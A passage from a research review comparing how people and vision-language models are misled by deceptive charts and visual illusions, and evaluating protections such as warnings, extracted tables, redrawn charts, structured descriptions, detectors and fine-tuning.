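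6. Redrawn chart: Qwen2.5-7B wrote code that turned the extracted table into a new chart, using the default settings of a plotting library called Matplotlib. The original model then answered from the new chart. If the code failed, or the chart was a map, it answered from the old one.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. In each cell, the first figure is for the 143 questions about misleading charts and the second is for the 124 questions about sound charts.

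| Method | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | +0.7 / +2.4 | +4.9 / −0.8 | +0.7 / 0 |
| Extracted axes | −0.7 / 0 | +3.5 / −4.9 | 0 / −0.8 |
| Extracted table | +5.6 / +1.6 | −3.5 / −9.7 | +2.1 / −6.5 |
| Table and axes | +5.6 / −0.8 | −0.7 / −7.3 | +1.4 / −2.5 |
| Table alone | +19.6 / −7.3 | +15.4 / −8.9 | +20.3 / −4.9 |
| Redrawn chart | +9.8 / −2.4 | +14.7 / −3.3 | +2.1 / −4.9 |

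Tonglet and colleagues report that the table alone raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points and lowered accuracy on charts that are not misleading by up to 8.5 points. The ranges shown here are slightly wider because they come from the scores listed for each model. On misleading charts, the table alone significantly helped all three models, and redrawing significantly helped two. None of the four methods that kept the original image produced a significant gain.

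### Information that did not help

The warnings had an advantage they would not have in practice, because the researchers already knew which misleader each chart contained. Even so, the largest gain, for Ovis1.6-9B, was 4.9 points, or seven more correct answers out of 143. The test statistics in the 2025 version of the paper imply that the warning corrected 13 of that model's answers and made six correct ones wrong. The gains came mostly from the real-world charts. An experiment of this size could easily miss a true benefit of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as that of the table alone.

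In the 2025 version, the researchers also wrote no warning for five kinds of misleader, such as cherry-picked data, that deceive only when paired with a particular question. These account for 18 of the 143 questions, which slightly lowers the maximum benefit the warnings could have had.

The extracted axes did not protect the models, even though they were usually correct. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the models wrote out the axes correctly for 20 to 25, but still answered wrongly on 15 to 18 of those. Tonglet and colleagues suggest that the models often ignored the text and relied on the image. Axis labels also don't help against some misleaders, such as 3D effects. The models most often got the axes wrong on charts with uneven tick intervals, where correct labels should help a lot. For these charts, they tended to write down evenly spaced values that were not on the chart.

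Correll and colleagues' participants also had the right numbers, but this did not protect them while the misleading picture was in view. The two cases are only loosely similar, because the participants were giving an impression, while the models were answering questions that had a correct answer.

### What the table alone shows

InternVL2.5-8B scored 25.9% when given both its extracted table and the image, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.1% from the table alone. The image may have led InternVL2.5-8B to the wrong answer even when the data were available as text, or Qwen2.5-7B may be better at answering questions, whatever the chart looks like. The experiment did not test InternVL2.5-8B on the table alone, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

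Results from two more models show how much the choice of answering model matters. ChartGemma, a small model that extracts tables well but reasons poorly, gained 27.3 points on misleading charts and 23.4 on sound ones when Qwen2.5-7B answered in its place. Most of that gain has nothing to do with deception, since sound charts improved almost as much. GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, lost 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on sound ones after the same switch, because Qwen2.5-7B is worse at reasoning.

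For the three main models, accuracy rose on misleading charts and fell on sound ones. A model that was better at answering questions would normally be more accurate on both, so at least part of the gain on misleading charts probably came from removing the misleading image.

The models also got some answers right by luck. Tonglet and colleagues checked 30 misleading charts for each of the three models and found 39 correct answers in total, 14 of which came from incorrect tables. This typically happened when the right answer was that the chart did not give enough information, because a table with missing values led to the same answer.

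Asking the models to reason step by step while using the method brought Qwen2VL-7B's drop in performance on sound charts close to zero and turned InternVL2.5-8B's drop into a small gain. Results on misleading charts did not change significantly. Without the method, step-by-step reasoning helped only modestly, except for InternVL2.5-8B, which gained more than 10 points on misleading charts.

### Redrawing a chart that the model has misread

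Redrawing is a fairer test of whether a corrected chart helps, because the same model answers before and after. Matplotlib's default settings remove some misleaders, such as inverted axes and unevenly spaced ticks. But the new chart can only be as accurate as the table it is drawn from, and the model has to extract that table from the misleading chart.

How well this works depends on the misleader. The table shows how often InternVL2.5-8B extracted the data correctly for six kinds.

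| Misleader | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 86% |
| Truncated axis | 81% |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | 50% |
| Inverted axis | 15% |
| 3D effects | 8% |
| Dual axis | 0% |

A truncated axis is relatively harmless here because the model only has to match the top of each bar to the axis. In charts with misrepresentation, the correct value is often printed on the bar or slice. In charts with two axes, the model has to match each line to its axis. In one example, it read both lines from the left axis, then switched to the right axis for the last year.

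The CHARTOM pairs allow a stricter check, because both charts in a pair should produce the same table. For each of the three models, the two tables matched completely in only 4 of 56 pairs and partly in another 13 or 14. Misleaders do not cause every mismatch, since a model can also misread the sound chart. But in many cases, a chart redrawn from the misleading version would repeat the false picture.

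Those pairs also give a rough estimate of how much perfect redrawing could help. Each of the three models answered 53.6% of the questions correctly with the sound CHARTOM charts, but their scores ranged from 17.9% to 25.0% with the misleading versions. If redrawing always reproduced the sound chart, it would add about 29 to 36 percentage points on CHARTOM. The actual gains, measured on the whole misleading set, were 2 to 15 points.

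Inaccurate tables do not fully explain why InternVL2.5-8B gained the least from the redrawn charts. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, its tables led to 13 fully correct redrawn charts, compared with 11 for each of the other models. It may have had trouble reading even the corrected charts.

### Comparing the rankings for people and models

None of the six methods exactly matches a protection tested on people, but most have a close relative.

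| Approach | Result for the three models | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the reader about the problem | Warnings brought no significant gain | Cues and warnings helped less than an accurate chart |
| Supply the correct numbers next to the chart | Axes and tables brought no significant gain | People who had typed in the right values still overrated differences |
| Provide a corrected chart | Two of the three models improved significantly | This had the largest immediate effect |
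| Replace the chart with a table | All three models improved significantly | None of the experiments described earlier tested this |

As far as the comparison goes, a corrected chart works better than a warning for both people and models. This is some evidence that protections can transfer from people to models, and Tonglet and colleagues' cautious conclusion allows for this.

Protections that depend little on the reader, such as correcting the chart, should transfer most easily from people to models. Warnings depend more on the reader. In the Dutch experiment on truncated bar charts, every type of correction, including the written warning, lowered people's ratings, but warnings did not reliably help the models.

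Redrawing a chart for a model differs from correcting one for a person in two ways. The Dutch team made its corrected charts from the true data, while the models' charts were redrawn from their own readings. In Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), people also saw the corrected chart alongside the misleading one and could compare them, whereas the models saw only the redrawn chart. Showing a model both charts might help it detect the deception, or the original might still mislead it, as seems to have happened when the models had the table and the image together.

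A newer study suggests that the plain look of redrawn charts would not be a problem for people. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the Dutch team, reports a test of corrections on 130 young people who were in vocational education or had just left it. The charts had truncated axes, wrongly scaled icons or 3D pies. Half-way through the survey, participants saw corrected charts either in the colourful style of the original or without colour and decoration. Both versions reduced the misleading effect, with no difference between them. A plain, accurate chart might therefore work equally well for a person and a model, if someone has the correct data to draw it from.

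### Do warnings work on stronger models?

The warnings may have failed because these three models read charts poorly. A reminder that an axis is inverted does little to help a model that cannot match points to an axis. Newer models read charts much better, so they might be able to act on a warning.

Tonglet and colleagues supplied the name of the misleader, but in ordinary use something has to detect it first. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash could do this. All three did better than people on a modified version of VLAT, a test of ordinary chart reading. But they did poorly when a neutral prompt asked whether a chart was misleading and how, although Claude did better than the other two. Earlier researchers got better detection with prompts that strongly guided the model, but an ordinary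 user would not know how to write such prompts.

A general warning does not require a detector. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried one on six recent commercial models in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. Each model worked as a web agent, a program that operates web pages for a user, and had to read a chart on a dashboard and submit a decision based on it. The researchers warned each model that the chart might be misleading and told it to check the axes, scales, labels and values instead of relying on whatever stood out most.

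The warning raised the average success rate on misleading charts from 40.8% to 45.6%. The rate was 76.4% on sound charts without a warning, so the warning closed only about 13% of the gap. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, while several other models hardly changed or got worse. Li and colleagues added the warning only to tasks with misleading charts, so the experiment does not show whether the warning would also make models distrust sound charts, as corrections seem to have done with people.

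More detailed instructions did not help either. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a seven-point checklist for examining charts, which is closer to teaching a person what to look for. The model solved 60 of 140 tasks with misleading charts, compared with 57 without the checklist. Between the two runs, 20 tasks went from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, which could be mostly random variation. Success on sound charts rose by a similar amount, from 112 to 116 tasks, so the gap between the two kinds of chart did not shrink.

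How a model uses a warning may matter more than whether it gets one. Mahbub and colleagues had models describe a chart's structure before answering, and the models often noted problems such as an inverted axis without being asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash could note the inversion and still answer from the line's appearance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note and got the trend right. This comparison comes from a small set of examples, but together with GPT-5.5's improvement it suggests that warnings can help models, though unreliably, and that some stronger models make better use of them. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

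### When a protection is worth applying to every chart

Without a reliable detector, a user has to apply a protection to every chart or to none. Table-based question answering raises accuracy on misleading charts and lowers it on sound ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how common misleading charts are. Suppose that a share *m* of all charts is misleading, and that the protection gains *g* points on those charts and loses *l* points on the rest. The overall change in accuracy is

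$$m\,g-(1-m)\,l$$

This is positive only if

$$m>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

In their text, Tonglet and colleagues give a gain of 15.4 to 19.6 points on misleading charts and a loss of 8.5 points on other charts. With these figures, the gains and losses would cancel out if between 30% and 36% of charts were misleading. This range is only an illustration, because it combines gains and losses from different models. If one chart in ten were misleading, a gain of 19.6 points and a loss of 8.5 would mean about 20 more correct answers on the misleading charts and 77 fewer on the others for every 1,000 charts.

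The same calculation can use each model's own scores:

| Model | Break-even share, table alone | Break-even share, redrawn chart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-7B | 27% | 20% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 37% | 18% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 19% | 70% |

The redrawing figures are especially uncertain because the losses on sound charts were not statistically significant. If the true loss were zero, any gain on misleading charts would make redrawing worthwhile. For GPT-5-mini, the table alone reduced accuracy on both kinds of chart, so it would not be worthwhile at any share of misleading charts. Redrawing raised that model's accuracy by only 2.8 points on misleading charts and lowered it by 3.2 points on sound ones, so it would break even if 53% of charts were misleading.

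Nobody has a good estimate of how many of the charts people show to models are misleading. Lisnic and colleagues found that violations of design rules were rare even among Twitter posts about a heated topic, so the share is probably well below 30% in most settings. It could be higher for a fact-checker who receives charts because somebody complained about them.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on a misleading chart does twice as much harm as one on a sound chart, *g* counts double and the range falls from 30–36% to 18–22%. Counting it double might be reasonable for someone facing deliberate deception, since the designer chooses which false conclusion the reader will draw.

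A detector would also lower the threshold, even if it made many mistakes. Suppose it catches 70% of misleading charts and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, and the protection works as well on flagged charts as on others. The gain is then 0.7*g* and the loss 0.2*l*, so the break-even share falls to between 11% and 14%. Tonglet and colleagues point out that a very accurate detector would also allow a different protection for each misleader. A chart with a truncated axis could go to table extraction, which handles such charts well, while one with a dual axis would need something else.

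## Protections built for models

Some protections rely on work that a model can do easily and a person can't. A model can write a full description of every chart it reads, inspect a chart before it receives the question, or train on thousands of misleading charts. Since 2025, researchers have tried all three, often with stronger models than the three mid-sized ones that Tonglet and colleagues used to compare warnings, tables and redrawn charts.

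### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues split chart reading into two steps:

1. The model writes a structured description of the chart. It lists the data values, the type of chart, the axis properties and scale ranges, and whether the chart is flat or 3D. An optional field has room for anything unusual.
2. The model answers the question from the description and the original image together.

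For the bar chart of 82 and 86, the description would include both values and the axis range of 80 to 90, perhaps with a note that the axis doesn't start at zero. The first step's prompt doesn't refer to deception, so nobody has to update it when a new misleader appears.

The table shows how the method changed the Deception Scores of all ten models. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Direct answer | With description | Change |
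|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 | −76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 | −49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 | −46% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 | −41% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.339 | −40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 | −35% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 | −25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 | −20% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 | +24% |

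Mahbub and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative improvement, but it made few errors to begin with, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B improved more than three times as much in absolute terms. Gemini's average error fell by 0.075 steps on the answer scale, or 60 steps in total over 800 pairs of charts. Reading a moderate rise as a moderate fall is a four-step error, so correcting 15 such mistakes would account for the whole improvement.

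Gemini 2.5 Flash started with almost the same score as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its score then fell. Flash sometimes identified a misleading feature but still answered based on how the chart looked. In other cases, its description of the chart was wrong. Mahbub and colleagues compared the two models on 50 misleading charts. On one of them, Flash identified a truncated axis but recorded the wrong value for Russia and based its answer on that value.

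The method also left much of the worst problem, inverted axes, unsolved. GPT-4o's score on them fell from 1.97 to 1.35. If each mistake shifted the answer by four steps, the model would still be reading about a third of those charts upside down. Qwen3-VL-32B was misled much less by inverted axes (2.11 to 0.95), but more by truncated axes (0.15 to 0.30) and wrongly sized bubbles (0.51 to 0.65).

A Deception Score can also fall because a model gets worse at reading faithful charts. The comparison gives only the scores, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions reduced accuracy on faithful charts.

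### Why text helped this time

These results seem to conflict with those of Tonglet and colleagues, whose three models did not improve significantly when given an extracted table along with the misleading image. The simplest explanation is that the later study used better models. Qwen3-VL-4B improved a lot despite being smaller than all three earlier models, so size alone can't be the reason. Its newer generation of models may extract data more accurately and use it better.

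The descriptions also contain more information than a table does. A list of values doesn't reveal that an axis is inverted, so a model given a falling line and rising numbers has to work out which to rely on. Yet adding the axis labels to the table didn't help the earlier models. The difference may be that a description can state the inversion, which a model would have to infer from the labels.

The two studies may conflict partly because they measured success differently. Tonglet and colleagues counted right answers, but the Deception Score also improves when errors get smaller. A model whose answer moves from four options off to one improves by three points on that pair but is still wrong. With 800 pairs instead of 143 questions, the later study could also detect smaller effects. Running the same models with the data values alone, and then with the axis information added, would help separate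 these explanations.

### Marking the suspicious region

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, tried to imitate how an expert inspects a chart. The model first examines the chart without seeing the question, using a checklist of parts that are often faulty. It returns coordinates and an explanation for each suspicious region, and a small program draws boxes around these regions. The model then answers the question using the original chart, the marked chart and the explanations, and is told to treat the boxes as a reference that may be wrong.

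Chen and colleagues tested the method on Misleading ChartQA, their own collection of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 ways a chart can mislead and 10 chart types. Experts wrote the first questions, GPT-4o produced variations on them, and experts and 20 doctoral students checked the results. Each question has one wrong answer that the misleading feature of the chart suggests, so the researchers could separate misled answers from other mistakes. The table shows percentages before and after the method for five of the 16 models in the first version of the paper. The researchers tested 24 models for the published version.

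| Model | Right | Misled | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.4 → 42.7 | 35.6 → 34.0 | 30.0 → 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 → 39.1 | 38.4 → 33.2 | 26.7 → 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2 → 38.3 | 29.5 → 35.9 | 36.3 → 25.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 48.0 → 48.8 | 32.0 → 32.9 | 20.1 → 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 30.9 → 22.4 | 40.6 → 45.9 | 28.5 → 31.7 |

Accuracy rose for most models, but often not because they had become harder to deceive. About four fifths of o1's gain came from fewer ordinary mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more right answers but was also misled more often. Only GPT-4o's gain came from resisting misleaders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone, without any boxes, had raised o1's accuracy to 38.1%, so the boxes and the checklist can account for only about half of its improvement.

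Chen and colleagues examined failures by hand and found that models had marked the wrong region in more than half of the cases. Even after marking the right region and explaining the problem, models got a third of the questions wrong. The collection contains only misleading charts, so the test can't measure how models respond when they look for faults in a sound chart.

### Separate paths for the picture and the numbers

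Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, built a more elaborate system called ChartCynics. It keeps the inspection of the picture apart from the reading of the numbers until the last step:

1. A detector finds the title, legend and axes and cuts out an enlarged image of each.
2. A model inspects the chart and these details against a list of known misleaders. It writes a diagnosis, such as "the y-axis starts at 15,000", and an instruction, such as to ignore the bar heights and read the axis numbers.
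3. Separate software transcribes the text and numbers printed on the chart.
4. A final model combines the diagnosis with the transcribed numbers. It has to match the numbers to the question, name the misleader, decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and explain why the tempting answer is wrong.

In the second step, the researchers withhold the question and the possible answers so that the model doesn't select evidence to support an answer it has already chosen. People can't easily copy this step, because a reader who opens a chart with a question in mind can't set the question aside.

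The system works with existing models, but Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained one, Qwen3-VL-8B, for the final step. A larger model first wrote worked solutions to 2,619 questions from Misleading ChartQA. It was given the true data and the tempting answer, but could cite only evidence visible in the chart. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to imitate these solutions. In further training, it wrote several answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for the right answer and a penalty of 2 for the one the misleader suggested. Other parts of the reward covered the quality of the reasoning.

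On 305 test questions from Misleading ChartQA, Qwen3-VL-8B gave these percentages of each kind of answer:

| Protection | Right | Misled | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| Table alone | 49.2 | 29.5 | 21.3 |
| Redrawn chart | 44.3 | 35.4 | 20.3 |
| ChartCynics, no training | 60.7 | 24.3 | 15.1 |
| ChartCynics, with training | 74.4 | 11.2 | 14.4 |

Stronger models improved without training. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 70.5% to 81.3% on the same questions, and from 68.2% to 86.4% on a second set of 110 deceptive charts from earlier research.

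The size of the training-free gain for Qwen3-VL-8B is uncertain. In a separate comparison of the system's parts, Zhang, Li and colleagues list the standard model at 52.1% instead of 45.6%, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to less than 9. The trained version had an advantage on these questions because the training and test sets come from the same collection and probably include variations on the same expert-written originals. But it improved just as much on the second set, from 35.5% to 64.6%, so what it learned also helped outside that collection.

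Zhang, Li and colleagues also argue that their system doesn't make models too suspicious of sound charts. The untrained system answered 94.3% of questions about 122 sound charts correctly, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a different model specialised in charts. But finding out whether the system lowers accuracy on sound charts would require testing the same model with and without it. The researchers did not include the version trained to avoid tempting answers in this test.

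### Exchanging one kind of error for another

Giving a model only the table extracted from a chart can reduce one kind of error while increasing others. Without the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's misled answers fell by 10.5 points, but its other mistakes rose by 6.9. On the second set of charts, misled answers fell by 10.9 points and other mistakes rose by 10, which cancelled almost all of the benefit. A model that sees only the table can't be misled by a slope, but it also can't detect that the extraction has missed a bar or assigned a value to the wrong year.

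This may also be why the table alone helped much less here than in the tests by Tonglet and colleagues, where it added 15 to 20 points. Their three models had scored slightly below chance on misleading charts, so they had less accuracy to lose without the image than a model that reads charts better.

ChartCynics is vulnerable to a different problem, incorrect labels, because its rules treat a value printed on a bar or point as true and a value estimated from the axis as less reliable. This works well when the labels are right and the shapes are distorted. But suppose a designer correctly draws two bars for values of 82 and 86, on an axis that starts at zero, and prints "186" on the second bar. Someone who glances at the chart sees two nearly equal bars and may suspect a misprint, while a system that follows the rules reports that the second value is more than twice the first.

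When a chart's label and drawing disagree, it is often impossible to tell from the image alone which is wrong, as with the mismatched pie charts in Ge and colleagues' pilot study. Such mismatches are the most frequent fault in Misviz, a large collection of real charts, where they affect 32% of the images. The label is probably right in most cases, so trusting it is a sensible default, but a designer who knows this rule can exploit it.

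The other steps create dependencies too. The model must accept the diagnosis unconditionally when it reasons about the question in the part of ChartCynics that inspects the picture. If the diagnosis were wrong, for example that a normal axis is inverted, it would turn a correct reading into a wrong one unless the mistake showed up in the transcribed numbers. Keeping the image available, as Mahbub and colleagues do, lets a model catch errors in the text, but it also keeps the misleading shapes in view.

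### Fine-tuning on misleading charts

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it adds no steps when someone asks a question. *ChartAttack* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on AttackViz, its collection of charts chosen because each had fooled at least two of three other models. The training charts came from PlotQA, a dataset of charts made from real data tables. The paper then tested the model on new PlotQA charts and on charts from two other sources, ChartQA and ChartX.

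Accuracy on the PlotQA test set rose from 41.7% to 52.2%. The set must also include charts that are not misleading, because the original model scored below 40% on every kind of misleading chart. Accuracy on misleading charts rose more, with gains ranging from 12 points for charts with items in a confusing order to 49 points for charts with badly chosen axis ranges.

| Source of the charts | Misleaders with higher accuracy | Accuracy on sound charts |
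|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 11 of 11 | 76.6% → 65.8% (−10.9 points) |
| ChartQA | 6 of 11 | 91.8% → 80.1% (−11.7 points) |
| ChartX | 1 of 10 | 94.5% → 70.6% (−23.9 points) |

Very little of the improvement transferred to charts from other sources. On ChartQA, the six gains were all below 3 points, and accuracy on inverted axes fell by 15 points. Training raised accuracy on truncated axes by 43 points for PlotQA charts but lowered it slightly for ChartQA and by 22 points for ChartX. The model probably learned patterns specific to PlotQA's charts and questions, since learning to read axes more carefully should have improved its accuracy on all three sources.

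Even on PlotQA, the fine-tuned model is worth using only if more than about one chart in three is misleading. This threshold follows from the break-even rule, given an average gain of about 21.5 points when each misleader counts equally. On ChartX, the model did worse on sound charts and on almost every kind of misleading chart.

The gains from training ChartCynics did carry over to charts outside its training collection. It used a larger model, was trained to write out its reasoning, and worked from a diagnosis and transcribed numbers. Any of these could explain the difference from *ChartAttack*, so the *ChartAttack* result is a reason for caution about one way of fine-tuning a small model and doesn't show that fine-tuning must fail.

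### Detecting misleading charts first

A reliable detector of misleading charts would limit the damage that protections do on sound ones. It could also serve both people and models, since flagging a chart could trigger a corrected version for a person and a change of method for a model.

To test detectors of misleading charts, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, created Misviz, a set of 2,604 real charts labeled for 12 kinds of misleading fault. About 70% of the charts are misleading. They gave models definitions of the faults and asked which, if any, each chart contained. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate at telling misleading charts from sound ones, at 84.1%, while always answering "misleading" would have scored about 70%. OpenAI's o3 was best at naming the faults, giving exactly the right list for 58.8% of the misleading charts. Both models date from 2025,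 so newer ones may do better.

GPT-4.1 caught 94.3% of the misleading charts in Misviz, and 84.5% of the charts it flagged were misleading. That works out to wrongly flagging about 40% of the sound charts. If one chart in ten were misleading, it would correctly flag about 94 charts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 350, so about one warning in five would be right. Ordinary charts may cause fewer false alarms than Misviz's sound charts, which come from an online forum for striking data graphics.

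Even such a detector would help somewhat. If the protection worked as well on flagged charts as on others, the detector would lower the share of misleading charts at which the protection breaks even from 30–36% to about 15–19%, based on the gains and losses that Tonglet and colleagues reported for the table alone.

Detectors based on fixed rules depend heavily on what they can extract from an image. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues built a linter that reads the axes from a chart image and checks them for six misleading design choices. On charts generated in the same way as its training data, 98.7% of its warnings were right. On real charts, only 63.1% were right, lower than flagging charts at random would achieve. The drop occurred because the software that read the axes could not handle the variety of real designs.

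Models make other kinds of mistakes. In a sample of 30 errors by GPT-4.1 on real charts, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting a dual axis because a chart had two lines, and ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices. Models also have trouble locating the fault. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew boxes around misleading features, the overlap with human boxes averaged only 13.1% of the combined area. Chen and colleagues' models had similar trouble marking the right region.

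*MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) reports much better detection. Its tool uses Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 to check a chart for all 74 known types of fault, explain each one it finds and generate a corrected version. On 450 charts, 94% of the faults the tool reported were real, and it found 98% of the real ones, for a combined F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. The same models scored 0.69 with plain prompts instead of the tool's structured ones.

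This doesn't necessarily contradict the Misviz results. The F1 score gives credit for each fault found, while the exact-match score requires the complete list of faults. The 90 sound charts in Das and Mueller's test came from academic journals, government reports and major news outlets, so they were probably easier to recognise as sound than the forum charts in Misviz.

MisVisFix has the common weakness that its corrected charts depend on extracted data, so Das and Mueller let users upload the original data if the extraction fails. That makes the tool useful to a journalist or fact-checker who has the data, but it doesn't help a model that reads charts on its own.

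### When the caption misleads

All these methods aim to help a model read the chart better, but a false conclusion may come from the words around the chart. For example, a chart may correctly show that infections fell in the month after a city closed its schools, while the caption says that the closure caused the fall. A perfect table of the data or a redrawn chart would not address the caption's claim, and the chart has no faulty region to mark.

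In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2026) test whether models detect misleading combinations of charts and captions. They classify the examples by reasoning error, such as cherry-picking, in which the author shows only the data that support a claim. They describe models' ability to detect such subtle errors as poorly understood, even though many models now do well on ordinary chart questions.

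A larger test on real posts suggests that this kind of detection is weak. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 16 models 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 from the collection that Lisnic and colleagues labelled. Half the tweets were misleading, some through their design and others through their reasoning. The models were told that a chart might or might not be misleading, but not which faults to look for.

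The researchers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.231, and the average was 0.113. By the same measure, GPT-4.1's results on Misviz come to about 0.6. Misviz leaves out errors of reasoning and its prompt defines every fault, so the gap reflects differences in both the kind of deception and the amount of guidance.

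Larger models tended to do better, but some of these errors can't be detected from a single post. A chart that covers only the three weeks in which deaths fell looks the same whether its author chose those weeks honestly or to hide a rise. Comparison lines can reveal such a choice to a human reader because they add data from outside the original chart. Blasilli and Angelini gave the models only the image and its caption, so the models had no such data to check against.

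## Whether a model should see visual illusions

The protections described so far all try to make a model read an image correctly. Some tasks also require the model to know how people will see the image. A model that checks a chart for a journalist before publication, for example, has to know both the actual numbers and what readers will think they are. Visual illusions are a good way to study this difference because the physical facts are simple and people's impressions reliably don't match them.

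### Three questions about two lines

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length with short strokes at their ends. On one line the strokes form arrowheads, and on the other they spread outwards like the tail of an arrow. The line with the spreading strokes looks longer to most people, even after they have measured both.

A model can face three questions about this drawing:

- What is there? The lines are equal, which is what somebody cutting wood to the drawing needs to know.
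- How does it look to people? One line looks longer, which matters to a designer who wants two strokes of a logo to look the same.
- What will a person conclude? Somebody who glances at the drawing will probably say that the lines differ. Somebody who has a ruler or knows the illusion will say that they are equal. A teacher who sets the drawing as a test question needs to know how many pupils will do each.

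A person's answers to the first two questions can differ. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked 52 people both questions. For ten of the 16 illusion images that worked, the most common answers were right about the figure and also reported the illusion. For the other six, people typically mistook the illusion for fact. Misleading charts can make the two answers differ in the same way, as truncated axes did for Correll and colleagues' participants.

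### The trouble with famous figures

Books and websites explain the well-known illusions, so a model may answer questions about them correctly without examining the image. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for this with images that resemble a famous illusion but are exactly what they appear to be. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is much longer than the other. An earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, had used similar images as controls, but Ullman made them the main test.

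He altered ten illusions in this way. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the altered images as real illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain control images.

Shinozaki and colleagues asked both GPT-4o and people whether the shapes in visual illusions actually differed and whether they appeared to differ. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the original illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then took the illusions for which GPT-4o had answered both questions correctly and altered them so that the difference was real. GPT-4o got both questions right for only 14% of the altered images. For 81%, it correctly said that one shape appeared bigger or brighter but wrongly denied that it was. People made no mistakes on the altered images.

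Claude 3.5 made the same mistake on 94% of the altered images, but it did so almost as often when the surrounding shapes that create the illusion were removed. It may have made the mistake mainly because it tended to call similar shapes equal, rather than because it remembered the illusion.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a failure comes from the familiar figure. The study tested 15 models on 27 illusions and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"). GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. With the surrounding pattern removed from both, it scored 96.6% and 52.2%. The drop was about twice as large with the familiar pattern (87 points against 44), but a good part of it had nothing to do with illusions,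 since the score also fell without the pattern.

Not every model behaved like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.5% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, so familiarity with the original figures didn't help it.

Sun and colleagues also tried two aids. The first was a measuring grid or alignment marks drawn over the image, which should help a person with either version. These marks raised the models' accuracy on the original size illusions in 13 of 15 cases but lowered it on the altered ones in 12 of 15, perhaps because they made the figure look even more like a textbook example. The second was an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. It raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 points but cut its accuracy on the originals by 84. The instruction seems to have switched GPT-5 from one default answer to the other, since comparing the sizes more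 carefully should have produced high scores on both.

### Watanabe's 460,800 answers

Watanabe (2026) tested newer models in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, the most detailed of November's studies of the problem. He drew 25 illusions, each in three versions. The normal version is the illusion itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the reversed version swaps the strokes at the ends of the two lines, so that the other line should look longer, and the control version has no strokes. He made four drawings of each version, with different colours, sizes and positions, for 300 images in total.

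Watanabe asked about every image with eight kinds of prompt. For the Müller-Lyer lines they were:

1. False fact: the line that should look shorter is in fact slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer?
2. Neutral: which line looks longer?
3. Warning: don't be fooled by appearances. Which line looks longer?
4. Physical fact: which line is actually longer?
5. Illusion: this is an illusion. Which line looks longer?
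6. Kind: this is an illusion of length. Which line looks longer?
7. Name: this is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Which line looks longer?
8. Truth: the lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer?

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. With three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions, they gave 460,800 one-word answers.

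| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory answers, physical fact prompt | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusory answers, truth prompt | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
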